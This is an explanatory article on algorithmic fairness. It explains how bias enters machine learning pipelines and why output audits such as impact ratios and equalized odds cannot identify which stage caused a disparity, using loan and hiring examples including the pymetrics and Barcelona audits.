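# Finding Where Bias Enters a Machine Learning Pipeline, as Distinct from Measuring Disparities in Its Outputs

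## What is the difference between measuring a disparity and finding its source?

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how automated decision systems treat different groups, and what to do when some groups fare worse. Most of these systems use machine learning. Engineers fit a statistical model to past records, and an organisation uses the model's predictions to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or extra medical care. A fairness audit compares the results by group, but finding the source of any difference takes other evidence and often other people.

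A *disparity* is a measured difference between groups in decisions, scores or errors, whatever its cause. A *source of bias* is a choice or fault at some step whose correction, against a stated benchmark, would change the disparity. The *pipeline* is all the steps from choosing what to predict to making the final decision, and a *stage* is any step at which someone could have chosen differently.

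### A loan model, stage by stage

A lender's model might approve fewer applicants from one group than from another. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle*, Suresh and Guttag (2021) follow a loan-approval system through its pipeline and name seven ways harm can enter. They use the word "bias" in all seven names, mainly because earlier writers did, but warn that it is overloaded.

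The lender first chooses a target. It can't observe creditworthiness directly, so it predicts who will repay on its usual terms. Suppose that employers and banks shut one group out for decades and its members earn less as a result. Even perfect records would then show more missed payments in that group, and an accurate model would approve fewer of its members. This is *historical bias*, which arises even when every sample and measurement is correct. For example, Amazon trained a résumé-rating tool on ten years of its own hiring records, and the tool learned to treat the word "women's" as a predictor of rejection. According to Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the data were accurate, and removing the gendered words did not help because the model used other proxies, meaning features that carry information about group membership.

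The next stage, data collection, can introduce *representation bias*, which means that the records include too few people from some part of the population for the model to work well for them. A lender with mostly urban customers has this problem when it starts lending in the countryside. Even a perfectly representative sample can have it if a group is small. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40, in which pregnant people might make up 5%, leaving the model little data about them to learn from.

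Each record also needs a label, the measured stand-in for the target. *Measurement bias* occurs when the stand-in is a poor reflection of the target, or when it works differently across groups. Managers who inspect one factory more often than another will log more errors there, whatever the quality of the work. In the same way, a lender whose staff watch one group's accounts more closely will record more late payments in that group. (A well-known health-care algorithm had a fault of this family, with past spending standing in for medical need.)

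The same kind of bias can affect features, the information the model uses to make predictions. Preprocessing adds further choices, such as whether to drop applicants who have no credit history on file or estimate the missing values. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) describes medical research in which different methods of filling in missing values gave very similar overall performance but left different accuracy gaps between groups.

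Training can go wrong in at least two ways. *Aggregation bias* comes from fitting one model to people for whom the same input means different things. An irregular income, for example, may be a warning sign for a salaried clerk but normal for a seasonal worker. *Learning bias* comes from modelling choices that widen a gap already present in the data. Pruning a model to make it smaller, for instance, limits its capacity, and that capacity goes to the most frequent patterns at the expense of rarer ones.

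Before release, the lender tests the model, and *evaluation bias* arises if the test data do not resemble the people the model will serve. Dark-skinned women appeared in only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face-analysis benchmarks, so developers who relied on those benchmarks could miss very poor performance on that group. Testing on unrepresentative data does not necessarily create a disparity, but it can leave one undetected when the model is released.

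The model produces a score, and the lender picks the threshold above which it approves. None of the seven names is specific to this stage, but it affects approvals most directly. If many members of one group score just below the threshold, moving it slightly changes the outcome for many of them. The last stage is use, where *deployment bias* means a mismatch between the problem the model was built for and the way people apply it. Loan officers might treat a recommendation as final, or the lender might reuse a default score to set interest rates. Courts have similarly used tools that predict reoffending to help decide the length of sentences.

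These categories overlap, as Suresh and Guttag acknowledge, and several can affect one system, but separating them is useful because the remedies differ. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imagined colleagues. One builds a heart-attack detector that misses more cases in women. After the colleague adds more records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, its performance for women improves. The other builds a hiring model that rates women lower and also adds many more records of women, but sees no change, because the labels are ratings by human assessors and the new records have the same bias as the old ones.

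They formalize this by writing the pipeline as a chain of functions. Let *X* and *Y* be the true qualities of interest, say a person's finances and creditworthiness, and *X′* and *Y′* the features and labels that the lender records. A sampling function *s* selects the people who enter the data. Two measurement functions, *r* and *t*, turn *X* into *X′* and *Y* into *Y′*. Training yields a model that maps *X′* to *Y′*, although the ideal model would map *X* to *Y*. A final function *h* turns the prediction, along with whatever else the loan officer knows, into a decision. Collecting more data changes *s*, but it is likely to help little if the fault lies in *t*, because every new label still passes through *t*.

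### Three things "biased" can mean

A person who calls the lender's system biased may mean only that its results differ between groups. We can check this by counting the results for each group, though the counts are less reliable for small groups. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, finds that standard metrics often flag violations in narrow subgroups when the differences are essentially noise.

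The same person may mean that some stage of the pipeline is worse than an alternative, for example that the late-payment label overstates one group's defaults. Or they may mean that someone acted wrongly, such as a manager who knew about the uneven monitoring and kept quiet, or a lender that broke a duty it owed to applicants. None of these claims implies the others. A team can inherit a defective label without being to blame for it. Two faults can also push approval rates in opposite directions and leave them equal, so an audit of those rates would miss both.

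A claim that a stage introduces bias has no definite content until the auditor specifies a benchmark, meaning the better alternative. This is fairly easy for the late-payment label, where the benchmark is the label that equal monitoring would have produced. The lender could collect that label for a sample of accounts. Historical bias is harder. The lender's pipeline may contain no fault if the benchmark is accurate prediction of repayment under present conditions, but the choice of target is at fault if the benchmark is the repayment record people would have had without decades of exclusion. Two auditors could agree on all the data and still disagree about whether the pipeline is at fault. Darapaneni and colleagues make a related point about re-weighting the data, a remedy they say embeds a judgement about how the world should have been.

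### The basic measurements

Suppose the lender tests its model on 400 past borrowers, 200 from each group, who have all since repaid or defaulted. The counts below are invented. "Approved" means the model would have approved the loan.

| Group | Repaid, approved | Repaid, rejected | Defaulted, approved | Defaulted, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 135 | 15 | 15 | 35 |
| B | 90 | 30 | 10 | 70 |

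The *selection rate* is the share of a group that gets the favourable decision. It is 75% for group A (150 of 200) and 50% for group B (100 of 200). The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For group B, it is 0.50 / 0.75, or about 0.67.

Error rates compare the model's decisions with the recorded outcomes. The *true positive rate* is the share of repayers the model approves, which is 135 of 150 (90%) in group A and 90 of 120 (75%) in group B. The *false positive rate* is the share of defaulters it approves, which is 15 of 50 (30%) in group A and 10 of 80 (12.5%) in group B. *Equalized odds* requires each rate to be the same across groups, and this model fails on both.

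A score is *calibrated* across groups if people who receive the same score repay at the same rate in every group. Say the model gives everyone it approves a score of 0.9 and everyone it rejects a score of 0.3. Among the approved, 90% repaid in each group (135 of 150 in group A, and 90 of 100 in group B). Among the rejected, 30% repaid in each group (15 of 50, and 30 of 100). The score is calibrated, yet people who would have repaid face a 25% chance of refusal in group B and 10% in group A. Calibration and equal refusal rates among people who would repay generally conflict when groups repay at different rates, as these do, at 75% and 60%.

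All of these are *observational criteria*, which an auditor can compute from the joint distribution of the observed variables alone. The table doesn't record how closely staff monitored each group's accounts, or who never got a loan and so had no chance to repay one.

A *causal graph* records such missing information in a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence which others. For the lender, one path might run from group to income to repayment to the recorded label. Another might run from group to closeness of monitoring to the recorded label, without passing through repayment. Either path would produce more recorded late payments in group B. Monitoring both groups equally would shrink the gap in the records if the second path causes it, but not if the first does. The arrows are assumptions, which someone has to justify from knowledge of the lender's business or from an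 experiment.

### What each kind of tool takes in and gives back

An *output audit* needs only group membership, the system's scores or decisions, and recorded outcomes, and it returns rates and ratios like those above. *Source tracing* is any method that tries to assign a disparity to a stage or to particular training records. Depending on the suspected stage, it may also need a second, better measure of the target, a history of how the data were gathered, the preprocessing code, the means to retrain the model with one choice changed, or a causal graph. It also gives a different kind of answer. For example, *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, can return a verdict such as "model-driven" or "label-noise" rather than a ratio.

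Researchers in educational testing, who worried about unfair exam questions long before machine learning, make the same distinction. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026) separates determining whether a disparity exists from understanding why, and assigns equalized odds to the first task and causal methods to the second. The common software toolkits for bias testing also serve the first task. Black and colleagues note that these toolkits test a model's predictions against popular metrics without showing which part of the pipeline adds to the problem.

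Measuring a disparity in more detail can show where it occurs without showing what causes it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, first found no statistically significant disparity in the overall figures. Women made up 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired. The auditors then examined each step of the hiring process and found five disparities that did not appear in the overall figures, including impact ratios of 0.786 in shortlisting for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time ones. They call this a pipeline audit, but the pipeline is the series of steps a jobseeker passes through. The results show at which steps outcomes for men and women differ, but not whether the cause is the agency's matching, employers' preferences or the jobs people apply for.

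In one lending case, investigators did both kinds of work in sequence. In 2020 the consumer lender Upstart, the NAACP (a US civil rights organisation) and the law firm Relman Colfax agreed to examine Upstart's model for racial discrimination, partly because it used details of applicants' education, such as the name of their college. According to Black and colleagues, the investigators first compared selection rates for Black and white applicants and found a legally relevant difference. They then looked for what US law calls a less discriminatory alternative, a model with equivalent performance and a smaller disparity, by building and testing models on many combinations of features.

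They found a less discriminatory model, but it predicted somewhat less well, and the rules don't settle how much performance a model can lose and still count as "equivalent." The search took so long that Upstart had updated its model by the end. Black and colleagues object that the search covered only one stage of the pipeline. If roughly equal performance is the standard, the finding is still some evidence of a source as defined above, because choosing different features changes the disparity. It doesn't show whether a different label or sample would have changed the disparity more.

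### Where the research has gone

Most fairness research has not tried to trace bias to its source. Black and colleagues searched eight leading conferences, mostly for 2018 to 2022, along with widely cited work from other venues, and screened about 1,000 papers on fairness. Only about 300 identified, measured, mitigated or documented a concrete cause of unfairness at a particular stage. Those papers concentrated heavily on statistical modelling, and within it on mitigation, usually by changing the training objective or the predictions to satisfy a fairness metric. Far fewer dealt with the choice of problem or the period after deployment. For some stages, including testing and validation, Black and colleagues found no paper that measured how much the choices made there affect fairness.

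Black and colleagues also report a classroom exercise that suggests finding the source of a harm is difficult in practice. After a 45-minute lecture on the pipeline, 37 students with earlier training in machine learning had to propose causes for a harm in a field of their choice. Many struggled. One group attributed a child-welfare tool's harm to Black communities to its recording only three racial categories, though no plausible mechanism connects the two. Others gave only "biased data" as the cause. These mistakes are familiar, but a single class with no comparison group is weak evidence.

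*A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) partly updates the 2023 survey, using a search refreshed in September 2025. Of the 95 studies selected, 75 aim to find bias, 56 to mitigate it and 21 to explain it, with some studies counted more than once. Six address the definition of the problem, while 31 address model development. Only two use a causal notion of fairness. The mapping is narrower than the 2023 survey because it draws on one database and on papers that mention both "software" and "fairness", so the two sets of figures do not form a trend. In both, fewer studies explain bias than detect or mitigate it. Neither shows how often bias enters at each stage, because both count papers, and researchers may favour the modelling stage because public datasets make it the easiest to study.

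## What does an audit of outputs establish?

An output audit can establish that a system favoured one group over another in a particular set of decisions, how large the gap was, and whether chance is a plausible explanation. The result depends heavily on what the auditor compares. In two 2026 audits of hiring systems, the detailed figures showed problems even though the overall figures looked acceptable.

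### How auditors carry it out

The auditor first chooses which groups to compare, such as men and women, or more narrowly, men and women over 45. The auditor also chooses which decision to examine. In hiring, this could be a software recommendation, a place on a shortlist or a job offer, and groups can fare equally at one of these and unequally at another. Finally, the auditor chooses the unit of analysis, such as a single job, all the jobs at one employer, or every application that a software vendor screens.

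After that, the work is mostly counting. The *impact ratio* is the selection rate of the group of interest divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the *four-fifths rule*, from the 1978 US federal guidelines on employee selection, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of *adverse impact*, a disparity large enough to justify a closer look. A ratio below 0.8 does not prove that the employer broke the law.

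The guidelines may be withdrawn. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that they rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the agency that enforces employment discrimination law has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, which is subject to review. Auditors still use 0.8 as a benchmark, even in countries where it never had legal force, such as Spain.

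A low ratio can be a fluke, so auditors add a significance test. The usual one, the two-sample *z*-test, compares the gap between two rates with the gap that chance would typically produce if the underlying rates were equal. With *n* applicants in the group of interest and *N* in the most-selected group, the combined selection rate is

*p* = (*sn* + *SN*) / (*n* + *N*)

and the test statistic is

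*z* = (*S* − *s*) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n* + 1/*N*)].

A *z* of 1.96 or more is statistically significant at the conventional 5% level. The invented lender from the previous section approved 75% of group A and 50% of group B, with 200 borrowers in each, which gives a pooled approval rate *p* of 0.625 and a *z* of about 5.2. With 20 borrowers in each group and the same rates, the impact ratio would still be 0.67, but *z* would fall to 1.6 and the auditor could not rule out chance. In very large samples, even a trivial gap becomes statistically significant, so auditors generally look at the ratio and the test together.

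### The pymetrics hiring models

The hiring-software company pymetrics asked job applicants to play online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. Its models used the results to recommend some of the applicants. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. They treated the model's recommendation as the decision, because an employer with thousands of applications is unlikely to look at people the software has not recommended.

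Across all positions combined, the models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants. The ratio of those rates is 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. The company's researchers had earlier published pooled figures that also passed.

Bommasani and colleagues argue against pooling because the guidelines apply to each job. They tested positions separately and counted adverse impact where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Hundreds of tests at the 5% level will flag some differences by chance, so they also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. It sets a stricter threshold for significance, so that on average no more than 5% of the differences flagged are false positives.

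| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

The 10.6% for Black applicants is 82 of the 772 positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. The study did not test the other 974 of its 1,746 positions, which may or may not have had the same problem. The 82 positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers for general readers, rounds the 25.9% to 26% and mistakenly reports it as a share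 of applicants rather than applications.

The choice of groups mattered as much as the choice of unit. Comparing women with men, the study found adverse impact against women in 1.75% of the positions tested, and those positions received 0.6% of women's applications. When it split applicants by both race and gender, the positions with adverse impact against Black women received 43.8% of Black women's applications.

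One weakness in the count of 82 is that the test checks only whether two rates differ, not whether the true ratio is below 0.8. A model with a true ratio of 0.83 could easily produce a ratio of 0.78 for one batch of applicants and still differ significantly from parity. The correction for multiple tests does not remove such cases. Some models with true ratios below 0.8 will also have produced ratios above it by chance and been left out of the count.

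### What could have caused the pymetrics disparities

The failures need explaining because pymetrics built its models to pass the four-fifths rule. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh et al., 2021) describes how it did this. For each job, pymetrics collected gameplay data from about 50 to 100 of the employer's high-performing staff and trained a model to distinguish them from a sample of other players. The training data did not include race or gender. Pymetrics staff then tested the model on a separate "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who had volunteered those details, and searched for the set of features that predicted well with the least disparity. Company policy was to deploy a model only if its impact ratio on the bias group was at least 0.8.

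In the summer of 2020, a team from Northeastern University audited this process in a study that pymetrics funded, and found that the company did what it claimed. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) cites the case as an example of good accountability. The later results do not show that the auditors were wrong, because the two studies tested the models on different people. Wilson and colleagues could not directly check whether the bias group resembled the applicants for any given job. The group contained only people who had volunteered their details and had come to pymetrics through whichever employers were its clients at the time. A model might score 0.85 on that group and 0.75 on the people who apply to a particular bank.

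Other explanations fit the same figures. The staff the employer chose might have had a style of play that is more common in one group, or the features might have acted as proxies for race. The company also customised the process for some clients, and the 2020 audit did not cover those versions. Chance probably played a part too, since a model that scores just above 0.8 in testing can easily fall below it in use.

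Bommasani and colleagues cannot tell which of these explanations is right. They could not see how pymetrics developed each model, had no independent measure of which applicants would have done the job well, and could not tell whether a less discriminatory model was available. They also did not compare the models with human recruiters screening the same people, so the Stanford HAI summary has no baseline for its claim that the tools "increase racial bias".

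### The Barcelona employment agency

In Barcelona, the auditors could follow candidates through more of the process. *Applied and Filtered*, the audit of the city's employment agency, covers about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy, from September 2017 to September 2022, and divides the process into seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, the agency assigns it to an analyst, and the analyst turns the requirements into search terms. TalentClue, a commercial platform, runs the search and returns a set of profiles. The analyst shortlists some of these, and the employer interviews and hires.

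The near-equal hiring figures for men and women work out to an impact ratio of about 0.93. The ratios for shortlisting vary much more.

| Jobs or candidates | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
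| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46–55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

Some of this contrast arises because the audit switches from hiring to shortlisting, not just because it breaks the figures down. Even the overall shortlisting rates favoured men, by about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 and 1.3 points in 2022. The hiring figures are also less reliable than the shortlisting figures, since the agency does not systematically collect data on what happens after it sends out a shortlist.

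The audit also found almost nobody aged 55 or over in the data, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The reason might be low registration, the agency's search practices or a cut-off in the dataset. An impact ratio could not have revealed the gap, because it compares only people in the pool.

The auditors name three possible sources of the shortlisting gaps: the mix of candidates, the platform's filtering and the analysts' discretion. They say they cannot separate these with their data, so the audit does not establish that the analysts caused the gaps, even though they make the shortlists. The agency kept no record of the search terms, the profiles the platform left out or the analysts' reasons. The data also lack candidates' skills and work experience.

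Differences in education could produce a gender gap in shortlisting without anyone considering gender. The agency shortlisted people with higher qualifications at rates 40–42% below those of high-school graduates, perhaps because many vacancies were entry-level. Women made up 58–62% of several of the higher education categories, so a preference against overqualified candidates would lower women's shortlisting rate even if analysts applied it equally to everyone.

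An earlier stage that disadvantages one group can even make a later stage look biased in that group's favour. Suppose 100 men and 100 women register for a job, and 40 of each are qualified. The platform returns 60 men, including all 40 who are qualified, but only 25 women, of whom 20 are qualified. The analyst then shortlists every qualified person the platform returned. That is 80% of the women and 67% of the men, so an audit of the analyst's step alone would find a gap in favour of women, even though the platform had already removed half of the qualified women. To discover this, an auditor would need to know who was qualified and whom the platform left out, and the Barcelona records contain neither.

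### How an output audit can mislead

Pooling results from different jobs is an easy mistake that can hide disparities within each job, and official guidance for New York City's hiring-audit law appears to allow it. Suppose a vendor's software recommends 60% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants for warehouse jobs, and the reverse for finance jobs. If each group sends 100 applications to each kind of job, the pooled rate is 50% for both groups, even though the impact ratio is 0.67 for each kind of job.

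Pooling jobs can also create a disparity that no single job has. Suppose one job accepts 80% of applicants from every group and another accepts 20%. If 90 of 100 people in group A apply to the first job and 90 of 100 in group B apply to the second, the pooled acceptance rates are 74% for group A and 26% for group B. The difference in outcomes is still real, but the place to look for its source is who applies to which job, not how applicants are selected for either one.

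Breaking the data down also has a drawback, because small groups make some disparities hard to distinguish from chance. The Barcelona data include only 285 entries for non-binary candidates. The agency shortlisted about ten of them, or 3.5%, compared with 11.9% for men, and that gap is unlikely to be chance. The auditors also report that the agency forwarded none of the 285 to employers, but this is weaker evidence of a disparity. The agency forwarded only about 0.5% of entries even for Spanish candidates, the group it forwarded most often by origin. At that rate one would expect it to forward only one or two out of 285, so zero would not be unusual.

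Small groups also make it hard to tell which group fares worst. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, ran a full audit many times on US census survey data, with subgroups defined by race and sex. When two runs used the same kind of model and differed only in the random seed and the records it sampled, the subgroup with the lowest accuracy was different in about 58% of comparisons. A subgroup that appears worst off in a single run may therefore appear so because of noise.

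Missing demographic data can distort a rate in either direction. Suppose a system selects half of the applicants in each of two groups of 1,000. Everyone in group A reports their race, but in group B only 150 of the 500 selected applicants and 250 of the 500 rejected applicants do. An auditor using the reported data would calculate a selection rate of 37.5% for group B and an impact ratio of 0.75, although the true ratio is 1. If group B's selected applicants had been more likely to report than its rejected applicants, the missing data could have hidden a real gap.

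Race is missing for 59.8% of applicants in the pymetrics data, and gender for 24% of records in Barcelona. Bommasani and colleagues expect the missing data to make them undercount the people and positions affected. That is reasonable for the totals but less clearly so for percentages, because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask about race, and those who allowed it may differ from those who did not.

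Tomar hid labels only from the methods that adjust the models, and kept the true labels for measuring the results. Hiding them changed which fairness fix the audit recommended in 37.3% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with complete labels changed it in 53.8%. These results don't show that missing labels hardly matter in practice, because a real auditor has no complete set of true labels for measuring the results.

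Error rates also depend on the recorded outcome, which is a further weakness. An analysis from Brookings, the US research institute, points out that hiring algorithms are designed to reproduce past decisions and can therefore reproduce the biases in them. Such a model will look accurate if the auditor checks it against more decisions of the same kind. Suppose that 80 of 100 borrowers in each of two groups repay, but closer monitoring of group B leads the lender to record 20 of its repayers as defaulters. A model that matches the records perfectly has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. Yet it rejects a quarter of the people in group B who would repay, and none of those in group A. The impact ratio of 0.75 would flag the difference in approvals, but it would be the same if group B really did repay less often.

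### A clean result with two biases underneath

Two faults can offset each other. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 in each group would repay. In group A, the lender approves exactly those 60. In group B, closer monitoring has inflated the late-payment labels, so the model refuses 15 people who would repay. A separate fault in the data drops some old debts from group B's files, so the model approves 15 people who will default. The approval rate is 60% in both groups, and the impact ratio is 1.

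Accurate repayment records would reveal the problem, since the true positive rate in group B is only 75%. The lender's own records might not reveal it, because they would list some of the wrongly refused people as bad payers. If an engineer restores the missing debts without fixing the labels, group B's approval rate falls to 45% and the impact ratio to 0.75, so an auditor checking approvals would mistake a correct repair for a new bias.

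Something similar happened in the 2020 audit of pymetrics, although there the offsetting was deliberate. Wilson and colleagues fed the system manipulated data about an employer's staff to see whether they could get a biased model past its checks, and they could not. Sometimes the software found no acceptable model, and sometimes it adjusted for the bad data and produced one that passed the four-fifths test. Pymetrics designed it to do this, and it may well protect applicants. But the training data were still faulty, and the finished model's impact ratio did not reveal that.

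## Why can outputs alone not show which stage is responsible?

Outputs can't show which stage caused a disparity because pipelines with different faults can produce the same audit figures. An output audit uses only a *joint distribution*, meaning the share of people in each combination of group, decision and recorded outcome. With two groups, two decisions and two outcomes, there are eight such shares, and auditors calculate selection rates, error rates and impact ratios from them. If two pipelines with different faults produce the same eight shares, every figure calculated from those shares will also be the same, so no calculation on them can distinguish the pipelines.

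Something is *identifiable* if the available data, together with stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. The source of a disparity is generally not identifiable from outputs. Unlike the small-sample problem in the previous section, this problem can't be solved with more records, because they only make the eight shares more precise. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* says that measures of association cannot uncover the mechanisms behind unfairness "even with unlimited data".

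The first premise is close to a definition, so the argument depends mostly on the second.

### One loan table, five explanations

Suppose a lender tests its model on 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. Lenders usually can't learn whether the people they refused would have repaid, but this one lent to everybody for a trial period, so it has an outcome for all 2,000 people. It trained the model on the same records. In the table, "approved" and "refused" are the model's decisions, and the outcomes are those the lender recorded.

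| Group | Approved, repaid | Approved, defaulted | Refused, repaid | Refused, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 | 120 | 120 | 280 |
| B | 320 | 80 | 180 | 420 |

The model approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, which gives an impact ratio of 0.67. The true positive rate is 0.80 in group A (480 of 600 repayers) and 0.64 in group B (320 of 500). The false positive rate is 0.30 in group A (120 of 400 defaulters) and 0.16 in group B (80 of 500). *Precision*, the share of approved applicants who repay, is 0.80 in both groups. An auditor would report possible adverse impact and a failure of equalized odds.

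At least five explanations fit group B's row exactly. In all of them, group A's row is accurate, and the model mostly approves people with high incomes and refuses people with low ones.

The gap may reflect a real difference between the groups. Suppose only 400 people in group B have high incomes, compared with 600 in group A. In both groups, 80% of people with high incomes repay and 30% of people with low incomes do. The records are accurate and the model uses them well. An auditor can't dismiss this possibility just because the gap is large. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) argues that some disparities arise from the prediction task itself rather than from biased data or imperfect algorithms.

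In this case, the labels are wrong. The lender recorded 100 good payers in group B as defaulters because the one branch they all used logged their payments late. The model learns to predict default for that branch's customers and refuses them. In fact, 600 people in group B repaid, the same number as in group A.

**A skewed sample.** Group B really had 1,250 borrowers, of whom 750 repaid, the same 60% rate as in group A. The lender's file contains all 500 defaulters but only 500 of the repayers, perhaps because the debt-collection department compiled part of it. The model therefore underestimates the chance of repayment for everyone in group B. Suppose the lender approves anyone whose estimated chance is at least 55%. The file includes 100 group B borrowers with middling incomes, half of whom repaid, so the lender refuses people like them. In the full records, 75 of 125 such borrowers repaid,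 so the lender would approve them if the model had been trained on those records.

Group B has 500 people with high incomes, but the lender recorded 100 of them as having low incomes because its form had no space for a second job. Of those 100, 80 repaid. With the correct incomes, the model would approve 500 people, of whom 400 repaid, and refuse 500, of whom 100 repaid.

**An ignored feature.** The same 100 people have second jobs, but this time the lender recorded the extra income correctly in a separate column. When the engineers simplified the model during training, it stopped using that column because the column matters for so few applicants.

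The skewed sample must have affected training to explain why the true positive rate is 0.64 in one group and 0.80 in the other. Testing a finished model on a sample with too many defaulters would not change its true or false positive rate, because the first is calculated only from repayers and the second only from defaulters.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy.

| Explanation | Remedy | Group B approved afterwards | Impact ratio |
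|---|---|---|---|
| Real difference | Nothing to repair in the pipeline; the lender could change its policy, for example by offering smaller loans | 40% under the present policy | 0.67 |
| Wrong labels | Correct the 100 labels and retrain | 50% | 0.83 |
| Skewed sample | Add the 250 missing repayers, or count each recorded repayer in group B 1.5 times, and retrain | 55% | 0.91 |
| Wrong incomes | Correct the 100 incomes and run the same model again | 50% | 0.83 |
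| Ignored feature | Retrain so that the model uses the second-job column | 50% | 0.83 |

The wrong remedy can do damage. Suppose the difference is real, but an engineer believes the sample is skewed and counts each repayer in group B 1.5 times. Applicants in group B with a 50% chance of repaying will then appear to have a 60% chance. The model will approve them, and half will default. If the labels are wrong instead, correcting incomes will achieve nothing.

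Several of these faults could also operate at once, which adds the problem of working out how much each contributes to the gap. According to the 2014 professional standards for educational testing, quoted in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research*, differences in outcomes may in most cases be a mixture of real differences and bias.

### Two scenarios that no output test can separate

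*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) shows that the problem in the loan table extends to a whole class of statistical tests, including equalized odds, which the paper itself proposed. It calls a test *oblivious* if it depends only on the joint distribution of the outcome, the group and the model's score or decision. The paper describes two scenarios that raise different fairness concerns but give identical results on every oblivious test.

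Let *A* be a person's group, either +1 or −1, with half the population in each. Let *Y* be +1 if the person repays and −1 if not. *R*\* is the most accurate score the lender can build, and *R̃* is the most accurate score that satisfies equalized odds. The function σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)) turns any number into a probability.

In Scenario I, group membership is related to repayment, and the lender has no feature that accounts for the link.

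- *Y* = +1 with probability σ(2*A*), which is 88% in group +1 and 12% in group −1.
- *X*₁ = *A*. This is a feature that gives away the person's group, such as the language they speak at home.
- *X*₂ = *Y* + noise, where the noise follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. This is a feature related to group only through repayment, such as financial activity.
- *R*\* = *X*₁ + *X*₂ and *R̃* = *X*₂.

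In Scenario II, group membership is related to income, and the chance of repaying depends only on income.

- *X*₃ is income. It follows a bell curve with variance 1, centred on *A* + 1 with probability σ(2*A*) and on *A* − 1 otherwise.
- *Y* = +1 with probability σ(2*X*₃).
- *R*\* = *X*₃ and *R̃* = *X*₃ − *A*.

The most accurate score in Scenario I adds or subtracts a point based on a person's group, which Hardt and colleagues say seems to be "profiling". In Scenario II, the most accurate score is simply income. Many people would object to a lender using the first score but not to one using the second.

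An auditor would get the same data from both scenarios. The groups are the same size in each. Within a group, Scenario I sets *R*\* = *A* + *Y* + noise, so the scores follow a bell curve centred on *A* + 1 for repayers, who make up a share σ(2*A*) of the group, and on *A* − 1 for defaulters. Scenario II defines income to have this same distribution.

The last thing to compare is the chance of repaying at a given score. In Scenario II it is σ(2*R*\*) by definition. In Scenario I, Bayes' rule multiplies a factor proportional to e^(*AY*), from group membership, by one proportional to e^(*X*₂*Y*), from *X*₂. The product is proportional to e^(*R*\**Y*), and scaling it so that the probabilities of +1 and −1 add up to one gives σ(2*R*\*) again. Someone with a score of 1 therefore has an 88% chance of repaying in either group and either scenario. Because *R̃* equals *R*\* − *A* in both scenarios,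 the equalized-odds scores match too.

Subtracting *A* from the score achieves equalized odds in both scenarios, but the effect differs. In Scenario I, it removes the profiling. In Scenario II, it gives two people with the same income different scores because of their group, which Hardt and colleagues describe as a form of "corrective discrimination".

The loan table follows the same pattern as *R*\*. In both groups, 80% of approved applicants and 30% of refused applicants repaid, yet the table fails equalized odds. Hardt and colleagues point out that when repayment rates match in this way, group membership adds nothing to the prediction once the score is known. A lender could produce such a score by profiling or by using income alone.

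They also analysed 301,536 real credit scores from 2003. With a single cut-off for everyone, Black people who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify for a loan than their white or Asian counterparts. The data contained scores and default rates by race but not the features behind the scores, so they could measure this gap but not trace its source. They conclude that a test for such gaps cannot prove that a system is fair or unfair.

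### Adding the features

Hardt and colleagues doubted that it would help an auditor much to have the applicants' features as well as their scores. In their scenarios *X*₃ = *X*₁ + *X*₂, and an auditor with all three columns still can't tell whether income came first or someone calculated the income column from the other two.

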